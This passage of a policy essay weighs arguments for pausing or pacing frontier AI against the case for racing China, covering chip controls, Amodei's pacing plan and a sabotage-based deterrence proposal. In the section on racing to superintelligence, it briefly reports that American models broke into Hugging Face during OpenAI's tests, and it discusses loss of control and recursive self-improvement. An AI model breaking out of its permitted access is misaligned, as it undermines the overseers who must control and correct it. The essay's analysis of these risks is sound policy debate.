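The texts also present companies' haste mostly as part of what makes AI dangerous, and rivalry between states as what makes that danger hard to fix. Some signatories go further than the text they signed. Zhao, for example, thinks competition with China would itself make AI development more reckless, which is close to the argument that an AI race makes war more likely.

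The silence about weapons has several possible explanations. Someone who fears losing control of AI has much the same fear whether a bank or an air force is using it. A narrower text attracts more signatures, and thezvi thinks the July letter was vague on purpose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all sold AI to the Pentagon, so a letter against military AI would have put many signatories at odds with their employers and with the government they were asking for help. Nobody has shown which of these reasons mattered most.

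### People who want a full halt

Some campaigners think pacing is nowhere near enough. According to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, the grassroots movement PauseAI wants an international treaty and an AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants governments to agree not to build it until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

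Nate Soares of MIRI went through the July letter clause by clause. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but thought the signatories were still "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also saw little use in promising better "security measures" against machines that can rapidly improve themselves.

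thezvi found some of this too harsh and defended the vague wording as the price of getting so many signatures. Soares is right that the wording hides a large disagreement, though. A signatory who wants a few more months of testing and one who wants to stop for decades can both ask for "the option to buy time", but they will want very different things if anyone ever uses it.

Supporters of a halt are constantly asked, "what about China?" Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this exchange in an imaginary dialogue. A supporter keeps explaining that the United States and China would negotiate a pause together, while an opponent keeps objecting to a pause by the United States alone. The supporter adds that low-level talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well, and that China has its own reasons to want a deal because it is losing the race.

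This answers a common misunderstanding, but talks between scientists do not amount to a promise by the Chinese government. China also may not want a pause even if it is behind, because a pause could lock in the American lead.

Supporters of a halt propose putting pressure on countries that refuse to join. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a version in which governments would track high-performance chips to enforce the halt at home, ban chip exports to countries that stayed out, and use the diplomatic methods they already use against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but its aim is to stay ahead, so campaigners would have to convince Beijing that the restrictions would end once it joined and that Washington would halt too.

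The 2023 argument that six months is too short for rivals to catch up doesn't support a halt lasting decades. It may no longer support even a short pause, because Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were nearing the best American ones by July 2026, according to Geo News.

The institute's other answer is that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Carroll said almost the same in July, writing that "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop even if it distrusted its rival, though it would still want proof that the rival had stopped too. But if a government expected to control superintelligence, it would see a halt as giving up the most powerful weapon ever built.

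## The case that a pause hands the advantage to rivals

People usually shorten the ceded-advantage argument to the claim that China won't stop developing AI if America does. The full argument has five premises and concludes that a country should keep developing AI quickly and refuse to pause, whether alone or under an agreement.

1. Leading in AI brings large military and economic power. If it didn't, falling behind would cost little.
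2. The rival will not slow down. If it would, both countries could pause and the gap between them would stay about the same.
3. Nobody could check whether the rival was keeping a promise to slow down. If someone could, the two countries could make a deal without trusting each other.
4. A lost lead is hard to regain. If it were easy, a country could pause now and catch up later.
5. A world led by the rival would be worse than the risks of haste. If it weren't, a country might sensibly accept second place.

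Anyone who rejects one premise can reject the conclusion, though a narrower version may still hold. For example, without the third premise, the argument still applies to a unilateral pause, but not to a joint pause that inspectors could check.

The first four premises are factual claims, mostly forecasts. The fifth is a value judgement, but it also depends on how China would use its power and how likely hasty development is to end in disaster. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true. This is a reason to hold the conclusion less confidently than most of its supporters do, but it doesn't refute the argument, because governments often prepare for threats they think are less likely than not.

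### What a lead would bring

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, argued for the first premise to Congress and the president in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work feared AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future wars, and argued that a country without AI throughout its forces could not defend itself against them. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commission also expected the country with the most productive and resilient economy to be best placed to lead the world.

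*AI Race*, Prasad and Welch's response to the 2023 pause letter, uses the Second World War to support the economic half of the case. German and Japanese forces had better technology and tactics early on, but the Allies could replace their losses and eventually outproduced them. American car makers helped build tanks and aircraft, and the United States supplied two-thirds of what the Allies needed. This is good evidence that economic strength wins long wars, but weaker evidence that a country must train the best model first, because a country can use AI in its factories without having invented it.

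Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the premise its strongest form in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress.

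He thinks the American-led coalition had about that large a technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and tens of thousands of soldiers.

This also supports the fourth premise. Aschenbrenner thinks that if AI models improve themselves quickly enough, a country only months behind might never catch up. But his argument depends almost entirely on the tenfold speed-up. If superintelligence only doubled the pace of military research, a two-year lead would be worth four years, and armed forces often tolerate gaps of that size. Armies would still have to test new weapons, build them and train people to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects that superintelligence will be able to destroy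 an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate, but James Fearon doubts this.

### A rival that won't stop

Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt opposed the 2023 pause letter because, he said, a six-month pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). According to the South China Morning Post, he wanted everyone to meet quickly and discuss safeguards instead. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, wrote in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023) that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates".

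China published a national plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute reports that Xi Jinping has set aside $150 billion for the effort. Herman writes that China carried on while Americans were calling for a moratorium.

These are reasons to think China wouldn't stop just because the United States had, but they don't show that it would refuse a joint pause. Herman also mentions that people in Chinese military circles worry about AI in nuclear decision-making, so a government that won't slow AI development may still accept limits on how AI is used.

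In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think China was making an all-out effort yet, but he argued that "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, China could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the best algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total. But an American crash programme might prompt China to make that effort. By Herman's account, the 2017 plan came less than two months after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat China's best Go player. If China's pace depends partly on America's, the second premise is not a fixed fact about China.

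### Promises that nobody could check

The commission supported the third premise with an argument about weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* judged that states had no feasible way to show each other whether a weapon was autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and no army would agree to that. Commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would bind only countries that obey the law.

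The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* makes a similar point about AI development, recalling that the Soviet Union went on rapidly developing biological weapons despite a treaty against them. That treaty had no inspections, so the example is better evidence against relying on promises than against verification. Verification is also harder for weapons software than for frontier training, which needs large data centres.

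Aschenbrenner's argument is better because it applies even if inspectors are fairly good. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But a secret AI programme could give a country a decisive advantage if a lead of months were enough. Inspectors would then have only those months to detect the cheating and governments to respond. He therefore considers a safety treaty fanciful, at least around the arrival of superintelligence.

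This makes the third premise depend on the fourth. If a country could recover from being a few months behind, slower and less perfect inspections could still deter cheating.

### Which outcome is worse

Schmidt and Work called the rivalry with China a "values competition" and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. Herman writes that in Xinjiang, the authorities have installed 160,000 cameras in the capital, Urumqi, and police check faces, irises and identity cards against a huge database of biological records. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make such a regime permanent, because robot police would never rebel. He says he does not know what China's leaders intend, but does not want to depend on their restraint.

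Anthropic also thinks the political system that produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone else. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in 2023, calling Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk of AI" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Andreessen can easily accept the fifth premise because he thinks AI has no goals and won't decide to kill anyone. Aschenbrenner takes that danger seriously, so he has to weigh it against the danger of Chinese dominance.

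*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a government might decide to build a superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, with human survival at stake, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it, because 10 percent is less than 20.

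The answer can change if they consider dominance terrible but less bad than extinction. If China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, holding back would mean a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Anyone who thinks dominance is less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction should then prefer to hold back, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. But if China were careless enough to have a 50 percent chance of losing control, building first would be better for anyone who minded Chinese dominance at all. These calculations leave out the risk of war and assume that building first would stop China from building its own.

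The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the earth's atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Most people who argue that a pause would hand the advantage to rivals don't say how large a risk of extinction they would accept to avoid a Chinese-led world.

### The weaker form

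A country may have a reason to keep developing AI even without the prospect of a decisive advantage. Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which competitors only have to avoid falling behind. They illustrate the second kind with the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker puts on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend.

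One historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and better armed than any rival battleship, and Germany hurried to match it. Neither country could gain a lasting lead, because the other could always build more ships.

On this view a country can recover a lost lead, so the fourth premise is false as stated. Prasad and Welch replace it with the claim that even a temporary loss is dangerous. If China briefly caught up and Xi expected it to fall behind again, he might attack Taiwan while he could. This view also commits a country to less, since it can keep a general technological advantage without racing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman described this as the dominant view in American politics in 2024.

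Prasad and Welch's version is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's, but its examples also count against it. The naval race didn't prevent a war, and submarines, in which navies had underinvested, mattered more than expected. Prasad and Welch also cite Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, when Japanese leaders thought their position would only get worse. A country might do the same if its rival were pulling steadily ahead, which makes the attack an odd precedent for their advice that the United States should increase its lead.

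### Dangerous weapons as a reason to build them

Karp accepts many of the dangers of military AI that supporters of a pause cite, but he opposes holding back. In his 2023 essay, he agreed that worries about AI were "not unjustified", that the software could enable lethal weapons, and that more autonomy would bring risks. He wanted limits on how AI connects to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he argued that rivals would punish any hesitation over military AI, and that a country needs a credible threat of force to negotiate at all.

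Palantir repeated the argument in a 22-point manifesto in April 2026, predicting that AI would replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). Palantir sells targeting software to the Pentagon. Karp acknowledged in 2023 that the company had a stake in the debate, and said its interests were aligned with the country's.

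The commission applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Its members feared that Russia and China would field badly tested systems, and noted that a Chinese company was advertising the Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. They trusted the Pentagon to do better because of its testing and Directive 3000.09. Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots replied that the commission's advice could lead such weapons to spread, according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. The commission's trust in the Pentagon looks less justified since Trump ordered it to rewrite the Directive.

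A weapon's danger is a good reason to have it only if having it protects you. A ship under missile attack may need automated defences, and a country may deter an attack by being able to answer it in kind. But neither defence nor deterrence works against every danger. American drone swarms wouldn't stop a Chinese swarm from misidentifying a target, and would add a second set of machines that could make the same mistake.

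The commission accepted part of this. It recommended that the United States promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and press Russia and China to do the same. Its members admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought the promises could still reduce each side's incentive to build risky command systems. The 2024 agreement between the United States and China was close to what the commission had recommended. The commission had rejected a weapons ban partly because nobody could verify it, but it was willing to accept an unverifiable promise when both sides had reason to keep it.

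### The bomb Germany didn't build

Karp ends his 2023 essay with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to explore building a nuclear weapon. In 2025 Karp and Zamiska called for "a new Manhattan Project" joining the government and technology companies. Many scientists joined the original project to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, and their reasoning resembles the argument that a pause hands the advantage to rivals.

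In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, argued that because no shelter could protect people on a large scale, the best answer to a German atomic bomb was the threat of another one. They recommended starting production as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. They thought it quite possible, though, that nobody in Germany had yet realised such a bomb was feasible.

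In 1942 Germany decided against a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, as Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?*. By the end of 1944 scientists at Los Alamos had learned that the Germans had given up. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because he no longer had a reason to be there. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up. The US Army and Navy doubted that there was a missile gap, but the government sidelined their objections and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), America's rapid build-up hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

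The early nuclear scientists had reason to fear a rival's bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, and all five major powers in the war attempted a bomb, as Ord (2022) points out. Governments can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, which had begun as a race against Germany.

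The history supports starting a precautionary programme when a rival's progress is unknown, but offers much less support for continuing it after the evidence changes. Large programmes are hard to stop because people's careers and budgets come to depend on them.

Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the nuclear age. He thinks the United States should win the AI race first and then offer its rivals a share of the peaceful benefits if they accept its safety rules. He says the world limited the spread of nuclear weapons this way. But the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly nearly two decades before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors, and by then neither superpower could dictate terms to the other.

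### Winning a race to something uncontrollable

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the winner of the race could lose control of something stronger than any army, because a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear bomb, could act on its own.

Katzke and Futerman develop the objection without claiming to know how likely loss of control is. They accept the assumptions behind a race and ask what else follows from them. A superintelligence powerful enough to overwhelm China's military could also overwhelm America's if it escaped control. If it produces an advantage so suddenly that nobody can catch up, engineers would have very little time to test their methods of controlling it. China would also have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it succeeded.

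Even a controlled superintelligence might not preserve American democracy, because the few people in charge of it could use the same advantage to stage a coup. That weakens the fifth premise, that an American victory would leave a free country in the lead.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think a race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But the numbers are invented, and a government that expected to control superintelligence would give racing alone a much higher score. If that score rose above 10, each side would want to race whatever the other did.

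Aschenbrenner replies that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. He agrees that a close race would be terrible, and that a narrow American win would probably be "pyrrhic". With a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous period for fear that China would catch up. With two years, it could stop for six months to check that its models were safe, or move much of its compute from improving them to learning how to control them. If China led and cared less about safety, Washington could not make it take that time.

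This is a strong reply if the leader is more careful, but being a democracy doesn't guarantee that. American models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, and American companies would keep competing with each other even if China were far behind. The leader must also be able to tell how far ahead it is. A government that feared a hidden Chinese programme, as the Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German one, might never feel safe enough to slow down.

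The reply also changes the original conclusion. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can "cash in" some of it for safety, which means slowing down at some point while China may still be moving ahead.

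## The case for keeping a lead and slowing down within it

Leopold Aschenbrenner would build up a lead first and give up some of it for safety near the end. Dario Amodei wants to start giving some of it up now, but not all of it. He expects that if Chinese projects pulled ahead, they would take the risks American companies were avoiding. In a passage of the September essay that Bauschard quotes, he wrote that even if nothing went wrong, China could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

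Amodei accepts both the main reason for slowing down and the main reason against it. He proposes slowing American companies while holding China back, so that the American lead lasts longer.

### Evaluators, companies and governments

The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order.

In the first, each frontier company hosts a permanent team of outside evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and most of the access that the company's own risk staff have, according to The Indian Express. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

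The rest of the plan depends on these evaluators, because no company will slow down for long if it suspects that its competitors are cheating. Anthropic committed to the step in September and has since begun working with evaluators. OpenAI made a similar commitment. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

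The second step is for frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Antitrust law makes some of this coordination difficult, so the companies would need help from governments, but Amodei wants them to start setting standards voluntarily while legislators work on the rest.

In the third step, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei ranks the possible deals by difficulty and would begin with the easiest. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check. Embedded evaluators don't remove that difficulty. If American companies hesitate to show everything to evaluators they invited, neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its AI companies.

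### How chip controls buy time

How long a country can slow down without losing its lead depends on its rival's speed as well as on the size of the lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace in half, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead would last a year, during which the Americans would make six months' worth of progress and so gain six extra months for safety work. If controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, the lead would last two years and the Americans would gain an extra year. If controls cut China's speed in half, the lead would stay at six months.

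Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On these invented numbers, getting two would mean slowing China by nearly 40 percent.

Anthropic's CEO wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using the same chips remotely in data centres abroad. A company that is short of chips can train fewer models and run fewer experiments. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, either of which would let a rival skip much of that work. He wrote that these measures, if done well, would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a report on Chinese reactions by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In November he backed three bills on chips, called Match, AI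 Overwatch and Chip Security.

Amodei has defended chip controls for years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects at lower cost, and some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had become even more important. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former Biden administration official who later joined Anthropic, asked where China would be now if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. That's a fair question, but a supporter of controls could ask it however well China did. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues more usefully that Chinese companies are keeping up but couldn't do so without American help. If that is right, the United States still has help it could withhold.

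Limiting distillation would give the United States a bigger lead, but a slowdown would then use up that lead faster. Chinese companies benefit from following close behind American ones, because they can copy outputs and adopt methods others have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help China would be roughly twice as far behind. Chinese companies also get less of this help when American companies slow down, so an American slowdown slows them too. Blocking distillation would weaken that effect by making China's pace depend less on America's.

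The measures are also hard to enforce. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that Trump was open to selling China some fairly advanced chips, Nvidia's H200s, and that his administration had held back from sanctions over distillation. Chinese companies could still rent America's best chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which go into precision-guided missiles and drones, so controls meant to protect a military lead could interrupt the supply of American weapons. Kyle Chan also pointed out that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

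### The November outline for a law

On November 30, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, Amodei published an outline of a law for frontier companies, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
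2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model could not help to build the next generation for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
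5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but does not propose specific levels.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. It gives people time to study each new model before that model starts building the next one. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan.

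A 90-day wait before using a new model for research would set a company back by less than 90 days, because researchers could go on using the older model. If the new model made research 50 percent faster, the setback would be about 30 days. If it made research ten times faster, the setback would be 81 days, and two setbacks of that size would use up most of a six-month lead. The wait would therefore delay a company most when self-improvement was strongest, which is also when people would most need time to check the new model and when a rival that skipped the wait would gain most.

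The definition of "much more capable" would matter a lot. A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the agency compared each model with one from several months earlier.

Anthropic has begun doing some of this voluntarily. Its own wait is only 14 days, with safety work exempt. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He described the six-week delay as "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead that long.

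Some critics think the outline is much too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. thezvi supports most of the outline but suspects a determined company could game any rule on risk reports.

thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. In November Amodei gave three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that it is possible to build it safely. Only one of those reasons has anything to do with China. If the other two are enough for him, even a perfectly verified treaty with Beijing wouldn't bring him round to a halt.

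### A plan from a company that sells AI

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei decide what to do about it. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Other opponents of the plan call it regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by established companies to write rules that suit themselves.

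This objection fits some parts of the plan better than others. Chinese models are often cheaper than Anthropic's and threaten to take its customers, so Anthropic would profit from chip controls and limits on distillation even if they did nothing for safety. It has less to gain from a delay to its own next model. In the November essay, Amodei also took two positions that a company trying to protect itself might be expected to oppose. He said federal law should generally leave states free to pass stricter rules, and companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

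He also wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone, which is close to Karpf's view. Readers have good reason to want independent evidence for his claims about China, because those claims support the measures that would most help Anthropic's business.

### Asking for cooperation while holding China back

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to slow China down. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, called this contradictory. China's foreign ministry said that "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has already hindered work on an international safety framework.

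The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to the coalition itself, arguing that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, governing it can't stop at the borders of the democracies. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification to begin before the next major leap in capability. Amodei's plan does include China and allows talks to start early, but China would be joining a system whose standards American companies and their allies had already written.

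Chip controls don't rule out every agreement. The United States and China made their 2024 promise on nuclear decisions two years after Washington introduced broad controls on advanced chips, and in September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But neither required China to give up much, whereas a deal to slow development could lock in the American lead.

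Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for an agreement in which both countries slow down.

That differs from Amodei's approach, although both may involve the same chips. A threat of this kind works only if Washington would withdraw it in return for a deal. Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls", and thinks a wider American lead would give both governments more room to agree on limits later. A wider lead might do that if China came to believe that it could not win. But China has less reason to sign an agreement if the controls will stay in place regardless.

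### A lead "as large as possible"

Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. That goal is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Slowing down reduces the lead, so a government that took the goal literally would never find a good time to do it.

He can partly answer this by arguing that restrictions on China could widen the lead without speeding up American companies. But China would see the same gap either way. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting.

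Amodei acknowledges a similar problem between companies. In the November essay, he wrote that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi doesn't think the added influence justifies the speedup, partly because a company can also set an example from second place.

A small lead has its own dangers, as Aschenbrenner warned. The best lead is presumably long enough to use but not so long that it frightens the other side into attacking. There is no good evidence about how long that is, or whether such a lead exists.

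### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Another proposal tries to slow both sides down by using the fear that a leading country would provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states won't let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, had opposed the 2023 pause letter, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, at the time.

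Suppose the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence. Chinese leaders would see two likely outcomes if it succeeded. The Americans could lose control of the superintelligence, which could threaten everyone's survival, including China's, or they could keep control and use it against China. China would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. If each government expects the other to do this, neither has much reason to start one.

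Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. The resemblance is only partial, because nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment for an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a rival from getting the weapon.

The threats might escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a state might secretly corrupt a rival's models or destroy chip supply chains. It also suggests that states might end up in this situation by default, without agreeing to it.

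For people who want AI slowed down, an important attraction of MAIM is that it would not require rivals to trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, unlike a race, which speeds them up. The proposal also weakens the ceded-advantage argument, because falling somewhat behind is much less frightening if sabotage would stop anyone from turning a lead into dominance.

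The historical examples are less encouraging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states sabotage dangerous projects. But none of the targets had a comparable ability to sabotage the attacker's programme, and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway.

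MAIM would also need a clear red line, and it is hard to say where that should be. The moment when a company moves from improving its products to trying to build superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which a Chinese official might call the beginning of recursive self-improvement and an American official might call ordinary software development. A low threshold would justify attacks on normal business, and a high one might leave too little time to act. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait could provide a more precise line, but a foreign government would struggle to check whether a company had observed the wait.

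Governments would have the same difficulty with hidden projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. Because a data centre's purpose is hard to see from outside, a government that feared a secret project might attack the wrong site, or strike early to be safe. Even destroying the right site might not be enough, because a company can keep copies of its models elsewhere.

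Even a well-aimed attack could escalate. The target might not know whether a cyberattack on a data centre was a limited warning or the start of a war, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the alternative is worse, since they expect a national crash programme would typically lead to extreme escalation. That is a good reason not to start such a programme, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would remain limited once commercial companies were approaching the same goal in small steps.

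*Against racing to AGI* raises the further problem that states and companies expecting sabotage will protect themselves against it. If they succeed, covert attacks and cyberattacks will stop working, and the only threat left will be missile strikes on data centres.

This puts MAIM in conflict with Amodei's plan. He wants frontier companies to be much harder to break into, and Anthropic has already found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. Better security would keep powerful models away from thieves, terrorists and Chinese competitors. It would also deprive China of the less violent ways to stop an American project it feared.

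## How the United States government has responded

Since 2023, American officials have generally responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that China wouldn't slow down too. In 2026, the government began restricting American companies' strongest models, also citing national security.

### The Senate hearing of April 2023

About four weeks after the pause letter, the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on military AI. Mike Rounds, its senior Republican, said, "The greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us," according to TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.*

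Rounds asked whether rival countries might pause too. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and a former member of the NSCAI, replied that a verifiable pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, Fox News reported. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said China already required its generative models to display "socialist characteristics". He feared such models would become the world's standard if America gave up its early advantage. Josh Lospinoso, head of the cybersecurity company Shift5, also opposed a pause.

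Matheny doubted that the United States would know what to do with the extra time. This was a reasonable objection in 2023, but it is weaker now if Amodei is right that researchers could learn a lot from another year or two.

The witnesses did not oppose all regulation. Matheny wanted the government to license new models, restrict open models that people could misuse, and make companies report very large computing clusters. A licensing office could delay AI for longer than the six months proposed in the letter, because it could hold back each new model until the model met its requirements. Three years later, Trump signed an order that explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

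### From Biden's memorandum to the AI Action Plan

In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster. The memorandum also set up voluntary government testing of new models before their release. Accompanying rules required agencies to keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

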